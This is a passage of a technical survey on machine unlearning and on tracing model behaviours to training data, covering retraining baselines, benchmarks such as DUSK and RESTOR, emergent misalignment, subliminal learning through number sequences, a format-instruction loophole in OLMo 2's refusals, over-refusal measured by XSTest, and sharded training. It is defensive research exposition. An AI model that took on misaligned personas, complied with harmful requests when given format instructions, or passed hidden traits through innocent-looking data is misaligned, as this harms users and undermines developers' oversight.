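*Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines the "deletion floor" as a model's error on deleted records after exact retraining without them. Records can have influenced the original model even when this floor is low. In the paper's experiments on materials data, retrained models often predicted deleted records accurately even though removing those records had shifted the predictions considerably.

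Accuracy on the removed data that is lower than the retrained model's can also reveal which data was removed, because a model that had never seen an example would not be expected to do unusually badly on it. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore counts scores that are too low as errors, as well as scores that are too high.

### How much retrained models differ

Two retrained models rarely get identical scores, so the operator needs to know how much difference is normal. Suppose the operator trains five models without the archive, changing only the random seed. With five models and roughly bell-shaped variation, a sixth retrained model has a 95% chance of scoring within

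$$\bar a\pm 3.04\,s$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean of the five scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. For the scores 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, the mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so the band runs from 6.2 to 15.8.

| Group | Original model | Five retrained models | Normal band | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the archive | 80 | 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 6.2–15.8 | 3 |
| Shared | 90 | 86, 87, 88, 89, 90 | 83.2–92.8 | 74 |
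| Adjacent | 80 | 71, 73, 74, 75, 77 | 67.2–80.8 | 69 |
| Distant | 64 | 63, 64, 64, 64, 65 | 61.8–66.2 | 61 |

The unlearned model's score of 3 on the archive's own facts is too low, perhaps because it refuses to answer. It has clearly lost shared facts that it should have kept. Its score on adjacent material fell by 11 points, but the retrained models lost 6 on average, and chance could explain the other 5. The 3-point fall in distant abilities is smaller but more suspicious, because retraining hardly affects them. With four bands, however, up to 20% of correct removals would fall outside at least one band, so the operator should train more reference models before concluding anything from a score as close to the edge of its band as 61.

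The range from the lowest to the highest score of five retrained models would be too narrow a band. If a sixth model were retrained, it would have a one-in-six chance of scoring highest of the six and a one-in-six chance of scoring lowest, so it would fall outside the range of the first five a third of the time.

Pass marks chosen without a retrained reference can be even worse. Yang and Yeung applied fixed limits on forgetting and damage to 45 combinations of model and random seed, and the retrained reference passed every test in only one. Even the original models, which had received all the training on the retained facts, failed the retention test in 41 of the 45.

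An operator who can retrain a large model five times could deploy one of the retrained models. The band is more useful for testing a method on a smaller model first, or when the source was used only in fine-tuning. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, needed only about ten minutes to fine-tune a billion-parameter language model on a standard unlearning benchmark.

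They also found that unlearned models can vary more than retrained ones. Researchers often start from one trained model and repeat only the unlearning. Lanyon and colleagues started from 75 separately trained image classifiers and ran unlearning on each one ten times. For most methods, the results depended more on the starting model than on chance during unlearning. *SUPREME* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which random labelling differed from the retrained model's accuracy by 49 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 34 points over ten seeds. A good published average is therefore weak evidence of how a method will do on a particular model, so operators have to test the model they will deploy.

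Averages over test questions can hide errors too. For each example, *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) measures how strongly 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained ones favour the right answer, then compares the two distributions. This can reveal that a method unlearns too much on some examples and too little on others.

The same kind of band also works for a model's internal activations. This helps because a model can pass tests of its answers while still holding the knowledge. When Yang and Yeung left the knowledge intact and only put a fixed penalty on the answers the model was meant to forget, it passed all their output tests in 12 of 45 cases.

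Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten image classifiers without one class of images. They measured how similarly two models arrange the same images internally, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On images of the removed class, pairs of these retrained models scored between 0.78 and 0.84, and another retrained model, kept aside as a control, averaged 0.80 against the ten. Six of the seven unlearning methods they tested brought accuracy on the removed class almost to zero, as retraining did, but all seven scored below the retrained models' range, with the best at 0.63.

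Two models can give identical answers in different ways, so a different internal arrangement doesn't prove that information survived. Yong and colleagues therefore fine-tuned some of the models on five images of the removed class. The retrained models that relearned the class took 44 to 48 passes through those images to reach 90% accuracy. Models that had unlearned the class with one method took 25 to 35 passes, and those that had used another took 15 or 16. In these models at least, the faster relearning seems to reflect information that unlearning left behind.

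### When documents share facts

DUSK, the benchmark of overlapping documents about invented professors, covers all four groups. The professors who appear only in the retained documents serve as adjacent material. Jeung and colleagues measured distant abilities with six existing tests, which cover general knowledge, reasoning, arithmetic, factual recall, truthfulness and social bias.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all five documents, trained a reference model on only the four retained ones, and applied nine unlearning methods. Four of these combine gradient ascent or NPO with either continued training on the retained documents or an objective that keeps predictions on them close to the original model's. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the removed document and subtracts the resulting change in the weights. TAU applies gradient ascent to the most memorized examples,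 then does the same subtraction.

The first three columns of scores show how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows the average score on the six general tests.

| Model | Removed document only | Shared | Other documents only | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
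| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent, retained training | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| Gradient ascent, original predictions | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 38.6 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO, retained training | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| NPO, original predictions | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 37.7 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
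| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

No method came close to the retrained model. The lowest score on the removed document's own facts was 24.3, nearly five times the retrained model's score. The highest score on shared facts was 74.0, whereas retraining would have left those facts almost untouched. Scores on the general tests barely reflect either the incomplete removal or the damage to shared facts.

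Jeung and colleagues stopped each run at the first pass through the data that brought the score on the other documents' facts below 70, so the experiment required every method to do some damage to those facts. Some runs fell far below 70 before they stopped, which makes the methods hard to rank. The comparison between columns is more reliable. Relative to retraining, eight of the nine methods damaged shared facts more than facts found only in the other documents, while RMU damaged both about equally. This makes sense because the removed document contains the shared facts, so unlearning it targets them directly.

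When Jeung and colleagues tested gradient ascent, raising the weight on the retained documents from 0.5 to 2 helped the model keep more of the shared facts. Raising it to 5 brought little further benefit and left more of the removed document's own facts in place.

They also checked whether the probabilities the model gave to the removed text revealed that it had been trained on that text. No method came within 5% of the retrained model on this measure. RMU left the model's behaviour on the retained text almost the same as the reference's, but traces of the removed document remained nearly as strong as in the original model.

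### Whether the earlier knowledge comes back

If a source taught the model falsehoods in place of facts it already knew, successfully removing that source's influence should make the model more accurate. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning can do this. They took 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, changed many of them, and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing the false versions, such as Nelson Mandela being born in the United States. They then trained Llama-3-8B on the passages and tried to make it unlearn them. The original model had never seen the passages, so it served as the reference without any retraining.

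The reference answered 65.8% of the questions correctly. In one version of the experiment, which mixed the false facts with true ones about unrelated subjects, training on the passages lowered this to 45.7%. The next table shows the effects of unlearning, including its effect on the answers that the false passages had spoiled. The "divergence" method pushes the model's predictions on the passages away from what they were before unlearning.

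| Method | Accuracy on all facts | Spoiled answers: correct again | A new wrong answer | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 35.3% | 21% | 66% | 12% |
| Divergence | 42.0% | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| NPO | 63.4% | 73% | 20% | 6% |

All three methods would score well on a test that checked only whether the false answers were gone. But gradient ascent mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. It also spoiled 32% of the answers that the false passages had left correct, compared with 4% for NPO.

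Unlearning with NPO did not use the correct facts, so the model must still have stored most of them alongside the false ones. NPO recovered well-known kinds of fact, such as citizenship, more often than kinds that the original model had recalled less reliably, such as causes of death. Removing the unrelated true facts from the passages before unlearning raised the scores of the other two methods, to 47.5% for gradient ascent and 57.7% for divergence.

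The experiment made unlearning easier in two ways. The false passages came at the very end of training, and Rezaei and colleagues restricted unlearning to the small set of added weights trained on them. The influence of a bad source mixed into ordinary pretraining would probably be harder to remove.

Recovery also failed after a messier kind of corruption. Rezaei and colleagues took ordinary encyclopedia passages and replaced common names with those of five of the famous people. For example, they replaced every "John" with Mandela. Accuracy on those five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and none of the three methods raised it above 32.4%.

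### Damage that standard tests miss

A fixed set of questions can only reveal damage in the areas it covers. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for damage that such a set would miss. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set doesn't contain the answer.

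They looked for holes in two ways. To find nearby holes, they had a language model write harmless questions about keywords from the harmful texts being unlearned. To find holes further away, they used reinforcement learning to train another language model, rewarding it for varied, valid questions that the unlearned model answered badly. A third model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, and how many answers got a 1, which usually meant the text was incomplete or meaningless. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent that also trains the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful prompts.

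| Method | Adjacent questions failed | Searched-for questions failed | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent, original predictions | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% |
| NPO, retained training | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% |

The figures for searched-for questions don't measure failure rates in ordinary use, because Ko and colleagues kept only questions that had already drawn very bad answers. They do prove that the damage exists, since the original models failed at most 1% of the same questions. The adjacent figures are better evidence of how common the damage is near the forget set, because nobody chose those questions for being hard. The model unlearned with RMU could not give a coherent answer about how virology relates to other sciences. Ko and colleagues had no model retrained without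 the harmful texts for comparison, but such a model would be unlikely to answer that question with gibberish.

Shin, Tapia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROKA* that somebody could also exploit this kind of damage by requesting a deletion chosen to harm some other ability of the model.

Adding the failed questions to the retained data worked poorly as a repair. When Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the LLMU model on the failed questions they had found, its answers to adjacent questions returned to about their original quality, but 10% or 90% of its answers to the harmful prompts became harmful again, depending on the training objective. They also tried unlearning from the start with the known failed questions in the retained data, then searching for new ones and repeating the process. After three rounds, the model gave no harmful answers but still failed 92% of the questions found by a new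 search.

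## Correcting a behaviour through the data that taught it

A developer may find that a model behaves badly and suspect the training data, even though no contributor has withdrawn anything. The developer then knows the behaviour but has to find the forget set. The obvious plan is to rank the training examples by their influence on the behaviour, drop the highest-ranked ones and retrain. The ranking is useful only if this works better than dropping the same number of examples at random.

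Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Researchers first reported it in 2025, when models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. As Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues explain in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026), bad medical advice has the same effect, while harmless versions of the same datasets do not, so extra training alone is not the cause. Models trained on insecure code also stayed well behaved if the training prompts explained that the code was for educational purposes. One popular explanation is that the training strengthens a harmful persona the model had already learned to imitate.

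### Dropping the most influential bad advice

Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, and had another language model grade the answers. The questions ranged from what it would do as ruler of the world to how to put out a pan of burning oil. More than 95% of its answers were acceptable before the fine-tuning, but about 45% were misaligned afterwards.

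They used EK-FAC influence scores to rank the examples by their estimated effect on the contrast between misaligned and aligned answers to the same question. This way, an example would not score highly just for teaching the model to give advice or write English. They then tried different ways of choosing a fifth of the examples (1,180) to drop, and trained 12 models for each, varying the random seed and the order of the data. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, an existing classifier of harmful text.

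| Examples dropped | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | About 45% |
| Least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The influence scores are informative, since the two ends of the ranking differ by about 15 percentage points. But dropping the most influential fifth of the data did very little to correct the behaviour.

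Dropping the least influential examples made the model worse, probably because they were the mildest and the remaining advice was more extreme on average. In one mild example, the assistant recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. In one of the most influential examples, it tells a user to explain a three-year career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate. Choosing examples by those traits changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence.

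### Why one fifth was not enough

Training on a random 5% of the examples (about 295) produced a slightly higher misalignment rate than training on the whole dataset. The rate reached 60% with the most influential 5% and was about 20% with the least influential 5%. A single pass through 1% of the data (59 examples) did little. When Paulo and colleagues repeated those examples to match the number of steps in the full run, the most influential 1% reproduced most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% barely caused any.

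Dropping a fifth of the dataset leaves 4,720 examples, 16 times as many as it takes to produce the behaviour. As with the two copied sources, no particular group of examples is necessary, because the others can teach the same behaviour. Even if a developer dropped the most influential 95%, the model would still give misaligned answers about 20% of the time.

Although the examples are redundant, some contribute more to misalignment than others. Paulo and colleagues also split the ranking into ten equal parts and trained models on one part at a time. Models trained on the top tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than models trained on a random tenth, and the rate for the bottom tenth was about 20 points lower than for a random tenth. In between, the rate mostly followed the ranking. Part of this difference reflects how well the examples taught the narrow task. After training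 on only the least influential fifth, the model gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on everything.

### Rankings from another model

Influence scores take a lot of computation, and scores calculated for one model may not be reliable for another. Paulo and colleagues repeated the ranking with Qwen and Llama models of various sizes. All the models became misaligned, but the examples that mattered most differed between them. Rank correlations between models were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for career and educational advice. Rankings from the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so noise explains only a small part of the difference between models.

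Filtering OLMo's data with another model's ranking usually moved the misalignment rate in the intended direction, but by less than filtering with OLMo's own ranking. A ranking from a model in the same family did not reliably help. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model's ranking had only half as much effect on the 7-billion-parameter model as the smaller model's own ranking.

We should expect this because the influence formula uses the gradients and curvature of one particular model. Training on an answer that a model would almost have given anyway changes that model little, but the same answer might change another model a great deal. When many examples can teach the same behaviour, even small differences of this kind can change how the examples rank by influence.

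### Looking for a concept instead of a text

Tracing the loss on one piece of text can favour training examples that share its vocabulary rather than the behaviour behind it. In *Concept Influence* (February 2026), Kowal, Paulo and colleagues describe a misaligned answer about revenge that also mentions identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

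Their alternative measures influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept such as "evil". If $a(x)$ is the activation at one layer on test prompt $x$, and $v$ is the direction, the influence of training example $z$ is

$$I_v(z)=\nabla f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z),\qquad f_v(x)=v\cdot a(x)$$

The rest of the formula is unchanged. For the answer about revenge, this version pointed to training examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

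Kowal and colleagues also derived two approximations that take less compute. Ignoring the curvature and simplifying the gradients gives the "projection difference", $v\cdot[a(z)-a(z')]$, where $a(z)$ is the activation on the training answer and $a(z')$ is the activation on the answer the model already gives to the same prompt. Leaving out the model's own answer gives the "vector filter", $v\cdot a(z)$. Suppose the training answer measures 5 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer measures 4.8. The projection difference is 0.2, which is low, as it should be, because the model has little to learn from the example, but the vector filter score is 5.

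| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The times for the top two methods leave out calculating the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

They tested the methods on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained unpleasant opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. Concept Influence was the best at finding the examples whose removal made the model less "evil", as graded by a language model. Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of examples could make a model much more evil than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the top-ranked examples gave a score about ten times higher. The methods that needed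 less computation did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes.

They also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a public collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning a Qwen2 model on the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the safest 5%, chosen with the vector filter, gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. So the developer could discard most of the data and still teach the model to follow instructions equally well. The improvement in safety is less impressive, because all of these evil scores are close to zero on a scale of 100.

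### Filtering the data of a released model

Researchers designed most of these datasets to cause faults. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, Goodfire, 2026) traces a fault that arose by accident in OLMo 2, a publicly released model. After its first round of fine-tuning, the model refuses many harmful requests, but after the next round it often complies if the request includes an instruction about format, such as "no more than 50 words".

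That round used direct preference optimization (DPO) on 378,000 pairs of responses. The responses in each pair answer the same prompt, and DPO makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and fulfilled afterwards, and averaged the differences in activation between the two responses. They then ranked every training pair by how closely the activation difference between its accepted and rejected responses matched the direction of that average. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response fulfilled a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response refused it, so the labels seemed to be swapped.

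| Change to the data before retraining | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects on standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | None found in mathematics, following instructions or refusing harmless requests |
| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at mathematics |
| Drop the data from four of the 20 language models that wrote the responses | 84% | No loss in mathematics |

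These are relative reductions, measured on 120 harmful requests that users had sent to other chatbots. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing, against $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model read everything. The $30 ranking gave the largest reduction when 30,000 pairs were dropped, but both alternatives did better for the smallest removal.

Dropping four whole sources worked best, and it requires only a record of which model wrote each response. But it may also have removed much more data than the other two changes, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Swapping labels worked better than dropping the same pairs because the swapped pairs teach the model to refuse.

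### Behaviours with no particular source

Rosser and Lee reported a less encouraging result in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They first fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, so they knew which examples taught the bad behaviour. They then retrained without 6,000 of the 12,000 examples, using several methods to choose which to drop.

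| How they chose the 6,000 | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing dropped | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 163 | 0% |
| Source label | 0 | 0% |

Filtering can therefore eliminate emergent misalignment when the bad examples are distinct from the rest and the filter catches nearly all of them. The 163 bad examples that the language model missed had no measurable effect among 5,837 harmless conversations, although about 295 examples of bad career advice were enough to cause misalignment when the data contained nothing else. Which bad examples remain also matters, since filtering with EK-FAC left fewer of them than the activation method did but about twice as much misalignment.

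Rosser and Lee then studied seven ordinary chatbot habits, including using bold formatting, presenting both sides of every question and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples from its developers' dataset, and dropped the 10% or 25% that seemed most responsible for each habit. This generally reduced the habit no more than dropping examples at random, except for refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the examples used "valid" together with a word like "feeling", yet dropping the 10% ranked most responsible did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

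Training only on coding problems also produced most of these habits, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them in an earlier phase of training, which included conversations with assistants, and that almost any fine-tuning on chat data brings them out. To test this, they cut off replies from the finished OLMo 3 just before the habit appeared and had the model from before fine-tuning continue them. It showed most of the habits too. If this explanation is right, a reference model retrained without the suspect examples would still show the habits, because they came from other data.

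Refusal did not appear after training on code alone, but adding the examples ranked highest for refusal brought it back. Refusal is the behaviour that Goodfire changed by filtering. Fine-tuning also seemed to have taught the model to tell users that their feelings are valid, but filtering mostly failed to change that. The project was short, used about 1% of the original dataset and trained only a small set of added weights, so some habits that resisted filtering might respond to it in a full-sized run.

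### Deleting an example and rewriting it

A developer can also keep an example but change what it teaches. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples and selected the 1,600 predicted to encourage abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most. They then compared deleting each group, doubling its weight, and replacing its answers, retraining the model each time.

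One example predicted to discourage abstention asks whether "Luxaeterna" and "Shambala" are similar music, or whether the assistant doesn't know. The original answer compares the two as if the assistant did know. Deleting the example removes a case of bluffing, while replacing the answer with one saying that the assistant can't verify the question's premises also adds a case of admitting ignorance.

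Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Changing the number of examples or the amount of extra weight did not help. Rewriting the answers changed abstention in whichever direction Luo and colleagues chose, and rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the answers were rewritten to encourage abstention.

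| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Encouraging" examples rewritten | "Discouraging" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The gradients help to explain the difference. If an example has gradient $g$, deleting it changes the total gradient by $-g$. Rewriting it changes the total by $g'-g$, where $g'$ is the gradient of the new version. Suppose the original answer pushes the model away from abstaining with strength 0.1, and the new answer pushes it towards abstaining with strength 2. Deleting the example then shifts the total push towards abstaining by 0.1, while rewriting it shifts the total by 2.1. Deletion only removes what the example taught, and many other examples in a large dataset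 may teach the same thing.

The good results from rewriting show that influence scores can be used to find examples where a new answer has a large effect. They do not show that the scores were accurate, because an influence score predicts the effect of a small change in an example's weight. Rankings from the smallest model were also useful for the other three, generally beating random selection by a wide margin.

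Deletion did even less here than in the experiment on career advice. Paulo and colleagues dropped 20% of a dataset in which every example was harmful, while Luo and colleagues deleted 2.5% of a broad mixture. The two results are compatible, and in both, deletion does not look like a strong remedy for a behaviour that many examples support.

### Side effects of rewriting

Models trained on the rewritten data also abstained more often when they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, 77% of abstentions were justified with the original data, compared with 68% after rewriting the "discouraging" examples. Its overall accuracy in deciding when to abstain stayed at about 70%, so more mistakes on answerable questions offset the gain on unanswerable ones. The gains were much larger on the two types of unanswerable question that Luo and colleagues had used for the ranking than on other types. The smallest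 model's score in mathematics fell from 38.7% to about 36%, but it fell about as much when they rewrote random examples instead.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. On a test of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, rewriting the most "encouraging" examples as refusals raised the share of safe responses from 79% to 88%. Rewriting them as compliance lowered it to 33%, and deleting them barely changed it (78%). Rewriting random examples as compliance lowered it almost as much, to 35%, so the ranking added little when the rewrites made the model less safe.

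Rewriting examples as refusals also lowered the model's score on XSTest from 52% to 25%. XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, and Luo and colleagues take the drop as a sign of over-refusal. However, the score fell just as far when they rewrote the same examples as compliance, so over-refusal may not be the whole explanation.

Rewriting the answers cannot satisfy a contributor who has withdrawn, because their prompts stay in the training data. It also adds a new source, the writer of the replacement answers, and the model may learn more from those answers than the developer intended.

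### Evidence that a reader would miss

Rewriting or dropping examples requires finding them, and the influential ones may not look relevant. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (October 2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues studied how small language models learn grammar from sentences that don't directly illustrate the rule being learned. For example, a model should prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" over the same sentence ending in "herself". Direct evidence for this rule would be other sentences in which a reflexive pronoun refers back past a relative clause. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" is indirect evidence, because it has no relative clause but shows that a plural subject goes with "themselves".

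Researchers trained five models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and calculated influence scores for 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained from scratch. For every pattern in all five models, accuracy fell more than it did when they removed random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

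Sindlinger and colleagues had checked only whether high-scoring sentences contained the tested pattern. This experiment shows that models also rely on high-scoring sentences that don't contain it. For most patterns, less than a fifth of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the pattern itself. The rest were only slightly closer in vocabulary to the test sentences than random sentences were, but much more likely to share some of the pattern's grammatical structure. A filter that searched for the pattern itself, or for matching words, would have missed most of them.

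Removing one pattern's indirect evidence lowered accuracy on the other patterns by a median of only 0.3 points, so the removed sentences were not just useful for learning grammar in general. The largest losses were mostly on patterns that the models had barely learned, which suggests that well-learned patterns have more redundant support. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters had missed.

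Subliminal learning is a more extreme case, in which the data contain no visible sign of what they teach. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, published in 2025, in which Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also appeared in a small Qwen model. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights. If that is right, the same numbers might be harmless with another training method.

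A person or language model reading the number sequences would find nothing to remove and no bad answer to rewrite. A taint label would still mark the numbers as the teacher's, and this precaution may be justified in this case even though the text shows no sign of the teacher's influence.

### Changing the model instead of the data

If a developer can't find the responsible data, or can't afford to retrain, another option is to change the model's activations while it runs. Researchers average the activations on misaligned answers and on aligned ones, and take the difference as a "misalignment direction" $v$. With $v$ scaled to length 1, they then replace each activation $a$ with

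$$a-(v\cdot a)\,v$$

which removes whatever part of the activation lies along that direction. Earlier work had found nearly the same direction in models trained on different kinds of bad advice. This raised the hope that one correction would work for every case of emergent misalignment.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (August 2026), Li, Dai and colleagues showed that different kinds of bad training data don't always teach a model the same direction. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. The researchers then tried to correct the model trained on bad medical advice.

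| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| From the same base model trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

Using a direction taken from the wrong dataset more than tripled the misalignment. This was one pair of datasets in one model, so it doesn't show how often that will happen, but it does show that a developer can't assume a correction made for one dataset is safe for another.

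Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment depends closely on the data that caused it. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts whose activations were closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern, which counts against the idea that the training just switches on a general evil persona. Changing the data's format but not its content, by rewriting medical advice as computer code or insecure code as advice, also changed the misalignment rate considerably. The versions in code format had rates about half as high on average.

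### Choosing a remedy

Before editing any data, the developer should check whether the model showed the behaviour before it was trained on the suspect dataset. If it did, as with most of the habits Rosser and Lee studied, dropping examples from that dataset is unlikely to help.

If the behaviour did come from the dataset, the case for dropping data is strongest when the developer can identify a whole source. Removing data by source label eliminated every trace of misalignment in the financial-advice experiment, and Goodfire got its largest reduction by dropping the data from four of the 20 source models. For data like the number sequences, the source may be the only way to identify what to drop. A ranking of examples is a weaker basis for deletion, because the examples below the cutoff can be enough to teach the behaviour again. A developer who has to rely on a ranking should calculate it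 for the model in question and keep removing examples until retraining shows that the behaviour has gone, comparing the result each time with random removal.

Rewriting is more promising when the behaviour is spread through useful data and it is clear what the model should do instead, such as admit ignorance or refuse a dangerous request. It is hard to apply to a political slant or a writing style, because people disagree about what should replace it. The developer also has to test for the opposite fault, such as refusing harmless requests.

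Removing a direction takes effect immediately and is easy to undo, so it could serve as a temporary measure while the developer investigates the data. The direction should come from the affected model, and the developer should measure misalignment on a wide range of questions before and after removing it. The removal leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the correction.

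## Training a model so that a source can be taken out later

A developer who expects to have to remove sources later can make removal easier by controlling which weights each source can change. This requires deciding before training what people might later want removed.

The simplest precaution is data filtering, or leaving doubtful data out of the training set. The model then has nothing to unlearn, but nobody benefits from the data, and the developer has to recognise it before training. Good records make a publisher's articles easy to recognise, but documents on a particular subject are much harder because the developer needs a classifier. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Using it would discard more than 8% of the training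 data.

Other designs let the developer use the data now and drop it later.

### Separate models for separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known design in 2019 and called it SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated" training. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into shards, so that each example is in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without exchanging any updates between models.
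3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save a checkpoint before adding each new slice.
4. To answer a question, run all the models and take a majority vote or average their predictions.
5. To remove an example, go back to the last checkpoint saved before its slice, and retrain that one model without it.

Removal is exact because the other models were never trained on the example. The voting rule must not depend on the training data, or it would have to be unlearned too.

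Removing a source after sharded training causes no collateral damage, since the result is what the same procedure would have produced without that source. But sharded training produces a group of models that each saw only a fraction of the data, and the group is often less accurate than one model trained on everything. Users get this lower accuracy from the start, even if no source is ever removed.

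### What a removal costs with 20 shards

Suppose a developer splits the training data into 20 equal shards, with a newspaper's whole archive in one of them, and trains a separate model on each shard. If the newspaper withdraws, the developer only has to retrain one model, on a twentieth of the data.

Now suppose the developer distributed the articles at random, and the newspaper withdraws 20 of them. With $S$ shards and $K$ deleted examples, the expected number of shards to retrain is

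$$S\left(1-\left(1-\frac1S\right)^{K}\right)=20\,(1-0.95^{20})\approx 12.8$$

Each shard has only a 36% chance of containing none of the 20 articles, so the developer has to retrain about 13 of the 20 models. With 60 scattered articles, the developer has to retrain about 19, which saves almost no time. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding saves time only when there are fewer than about three requests per shard. A full archive of thousands of articles, scattered at random, would almost certainly have articles in every shard.

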